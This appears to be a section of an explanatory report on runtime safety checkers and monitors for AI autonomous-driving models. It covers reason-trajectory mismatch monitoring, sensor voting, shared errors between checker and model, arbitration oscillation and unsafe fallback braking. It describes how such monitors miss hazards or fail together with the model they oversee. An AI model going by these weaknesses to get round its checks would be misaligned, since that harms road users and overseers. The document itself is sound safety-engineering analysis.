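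A monitor could check whether Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory matches its stated reason. *Drive the Thoughts* examined 100 cases in which the reason was sound. Human reviewers found that 26 trajectories did not match the reason, and 7 of these were unsafe. Of the 74 matching trajectories, 2 were unsafe. A monitor that detected every mismatch perfectly would therefore have interrupted 19 of the 91 safe trajectories and missed 2 of the 9 unsafe ones. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so these are not rates for ordinary driving.

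Developers can reduce false alarms by requiring agreement between sensors. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), BMW's Personal Pilot L3 switches to a fallback trajectory when the car violates at least two safety constraints, each calculated from a single sensor channel. Suppose there are three independent channels, each of which misses 1 per cent of hazards and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of harmless scenes:

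| Rule for intervening | False alarms | Missed hazards |
|---|---|---|
| One given channel detects a hazard | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Any of the three detects a hazard | About 3 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| At least two detect a hazard | About 3 in 10,000 | About 3 in 10,000 |

Voting among the three channels misses fewer hazards and raises fewer false alarms than a single channel does. Compared with a rule that trusts any alarm, however, voting misses about 300 times as many hazards and raises one-hundredth as many false alarms. At night, only the lidar may detect a pedestrian in dark clothes, and the other two channels would then outvote it.

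### When the checker shares the model's mistake

The following-distance formula can protect only road users that are in the checker's input. If perception misses a pedestrian, the planner may plan a path through her, and the checker cannot calculate the distance to her.

A wrong speed can be just as dangerous. Suppose the car ahead is 45 metres away and has slowed to 12 metres per second, but the tracker still reports 20. The checker calculates that a gap of 40.4 metres is enough and accepts the trajectory, although the true requirement is 56.4 metres. If the driving model uses the same track, the same error can keep it from slowing down, even though both parts calculate correctly from the information they receive.

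The risk of such shared errors depends on where the checker gets its information:

| Design | Source of the checker's information | Possible shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Partly the model's decoder; other inputs not published | Unclear |
| GM | Can be the same tracks and maps that the planner uses | A missing or misplaced object |
| NVIDIA | A separate perception and planning stack | A blinded sensor, if both stacks depend on it |
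| Mobileye's braking example | Radar checks the camera, with lidar as the fallback | Weather that affects several sensors |
| BMW | Separate sensor channels | Weather that affects several sensors |
| Wayve | The driving system itself | Any error in its view of the road |

Waymo calls its validation layer independent, but it wrote in December 2025 that the decoder that generates the trajectories also supplies "signals for trajectory validation". The layer might combine these signals with its own processing of the sensor data, and Waymo does not describe how much it relies on each. NVIDIA promises more separation, writing that its classical stack provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution.

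Separation matters because the mathematical case for a checker depends on it. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz claim that Primary-Guardian-Fallback provides the same benefit as their majority vote of three sensors. If each part fails independently in one of every 1,000 cases, the whole system fails in about three of every million cases.

Now suppose that one tenth of the primary's failures come from a perception error that also makes the guardian fail. The primary and guardian then fail together about once in 10,000 cases, or 100 times in a million. This overlap makes the system more than 30 times as likely to fail, even though each part is as reliable as before.

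*The Safety Shell* (2023) found a similar effect when it compared designs with several parallel driving channels in simulated traffic. Collisions increased in three of the designs when the same weakness affected both the first and second channels. A third channel clearly helped the car keep driving, but it had its own limitations.

Independent channels disagree more often, however, and then something has to decide between them. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a system that combines different AI perception models with a separate path that uses no AI. Its designers added a voter because the AI models can contradict one another, and they derive the voter's thresholds from a hazard analysis. An additional layer of protection can thus create an additional interface, with a decision rule that must be correct.

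### Switching between two planners

Arbitration can be dangerous even when both planners propose safe paths. Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second towards an obstacle 30 metres ahead. One planner proposes a safe path to the left of the obstacle, and the other proposes a safe path to the right. The arbitration layer compares their scores ten times a second, but the scores are almost equal and the higher-scoring path keeps changing.

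The car steers a little to the left, then a little to the right, and stays in line with the obstacle. After one second it is 15 metres away. Braking at 7 m/s², it needs 16.1 metres to stop, so it can no longer stop in time and may have too little room to steer around the obstacle. Each trajectory was safe when the layer selected it, and the layer always chose the one with the higher score.

A single planner and a checker can also work against each other. If the checker brakes until the gap is just long enough, the planner may immediately accelerate back to the shorter gap it normally keeps, making the checker brake again. Uber avoided a related conflict, over which system's commands should take priority, by switching off Volvo's emergency braking.

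The usual remedy is to stick with a decision for a while. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a runtime that checks a recovery trajectory and then commits the car to it, so that a multi-stage manoeuvre does not restart at every control step. The runtime considers the normal planner's proposals again when the manoeuvre ends.

Committing to a manoeuvre creates the opposite danger, since the car may continue with a plan that no longer fits the traffic. *AutoAgent0* therefore keeps checking for new hazards and for signs that the manoeuvre has stalled. These checks differ from the full check at the start, so engineers also have to work out whether the car could continue on a trajectory that the full check would now reject.

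### When the fallback is unsafe

*AutoAgent0* brakes if no trajectory passes its check. This braking does not have to pass the same check and "does not carry the same admission assurance" as a verified trajectory. The exception is hard to avoid, since a moving car always has to do something, and braking is often the least harmful choice.

But it can also cause a crash. Suppose the car travels at 25 metres per second with a lorry 30 metres behind it. The checker rejects a trajectory, and the fallback brakes at 7 m/s². The lorry driver needs one second to respond and can brake at only 5 m/s². The following-distance formula, applied to the lorry with no acceleration during the response time, requires a gap of

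25 + 25² ÷ 10 − 25² ÷ 14 = 42.9 metres

The lorry is too close and hits the stopped car at about 25 mph. Under RSS, the lorry driver would be responsible for following too closely, but that doesn't make the passengers any safer. If the checker rejected the trajectory because of a false alarm, the collision would not have happened without the checker.

A fallback can be gentler if it starts earlier or has more options. In *The Safety Shell*, the RSS interventions required braking at 8 m/s², whereas the three-channel design braked this hard in only one test scenario, and only at higher speeds. Stopping can also be safer than pulling over, as it would have been when the Cruise car tried to pull over with a woman trapped underneath.

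Faults in the fallback logic can also depend on a combination of conditions. *SafetyNet* reports one in simulation that occurred when the car was driving close to the dividing line and an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed.

### What engineers can name, and what the checker cannot reach

An analyst can describe the hazards of a simple rule-based checker in STPA terms. For example, the checker gives an unsafe command if it accepts a trajectory when the car ahead is slower than reported. An engineer can reproduce this by feeding the checker a false speed, and can then write a constraint, such as requiring a second, independent speed measurement. After changing a parameter, the engineer can replay recorded drives and list every trajectory whose result changed. Engineers cannot make such a list in advance for a change to a model's training.

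A safety checker brings back interface hazards, but on a smaller scale and in a form people can identify. The interface between the model and the checker carries a trajectory, a few measurements and the checker's answer, instead of the many messages in a modular stack. This advantage shrinks if the checker is itself a trained model, as part of Waymo's validation layer may be. It also shrinks when an arbitration layer chooses between two complete stacks, because one of them may still contain all the messages of a modular stack.

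Developers also have to repeat the analysis whenever they retrain the driving model. A new version may propose trajectories that the old one never did, and the checker may respond to them in ways that nobody has tested. Waymo's school-bus failures arose in a similar way, when a new predictor triggered an older feature.

The checker limits some consequences of the model's errors but does not remove their causes. It may not intervene if the car stops when it should drive on, because a stationary car keeps a safe distance from everything ahead. Alpamayo-1.5 once got stuck on an empty road because of nonexistent speed bumps and animals. A developer could add a rule that makes the car move when the road is clear, but the car would then need to detect reliably when it should wait.

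A distance rule also may not help with dangers that have not yet become conflicts. Suppose a woman is standing at the kerb, looking at her phone. A careful driver would slow down before she moves. If the driving model ignores her, its plan to continue at full speed may satisfy every rule as long as she stays on the pavement. The simplified checker receives her position and speed but not where she is looking. When she steps out, the checker can reject the next trajectory, but the car may already be too close to stop.
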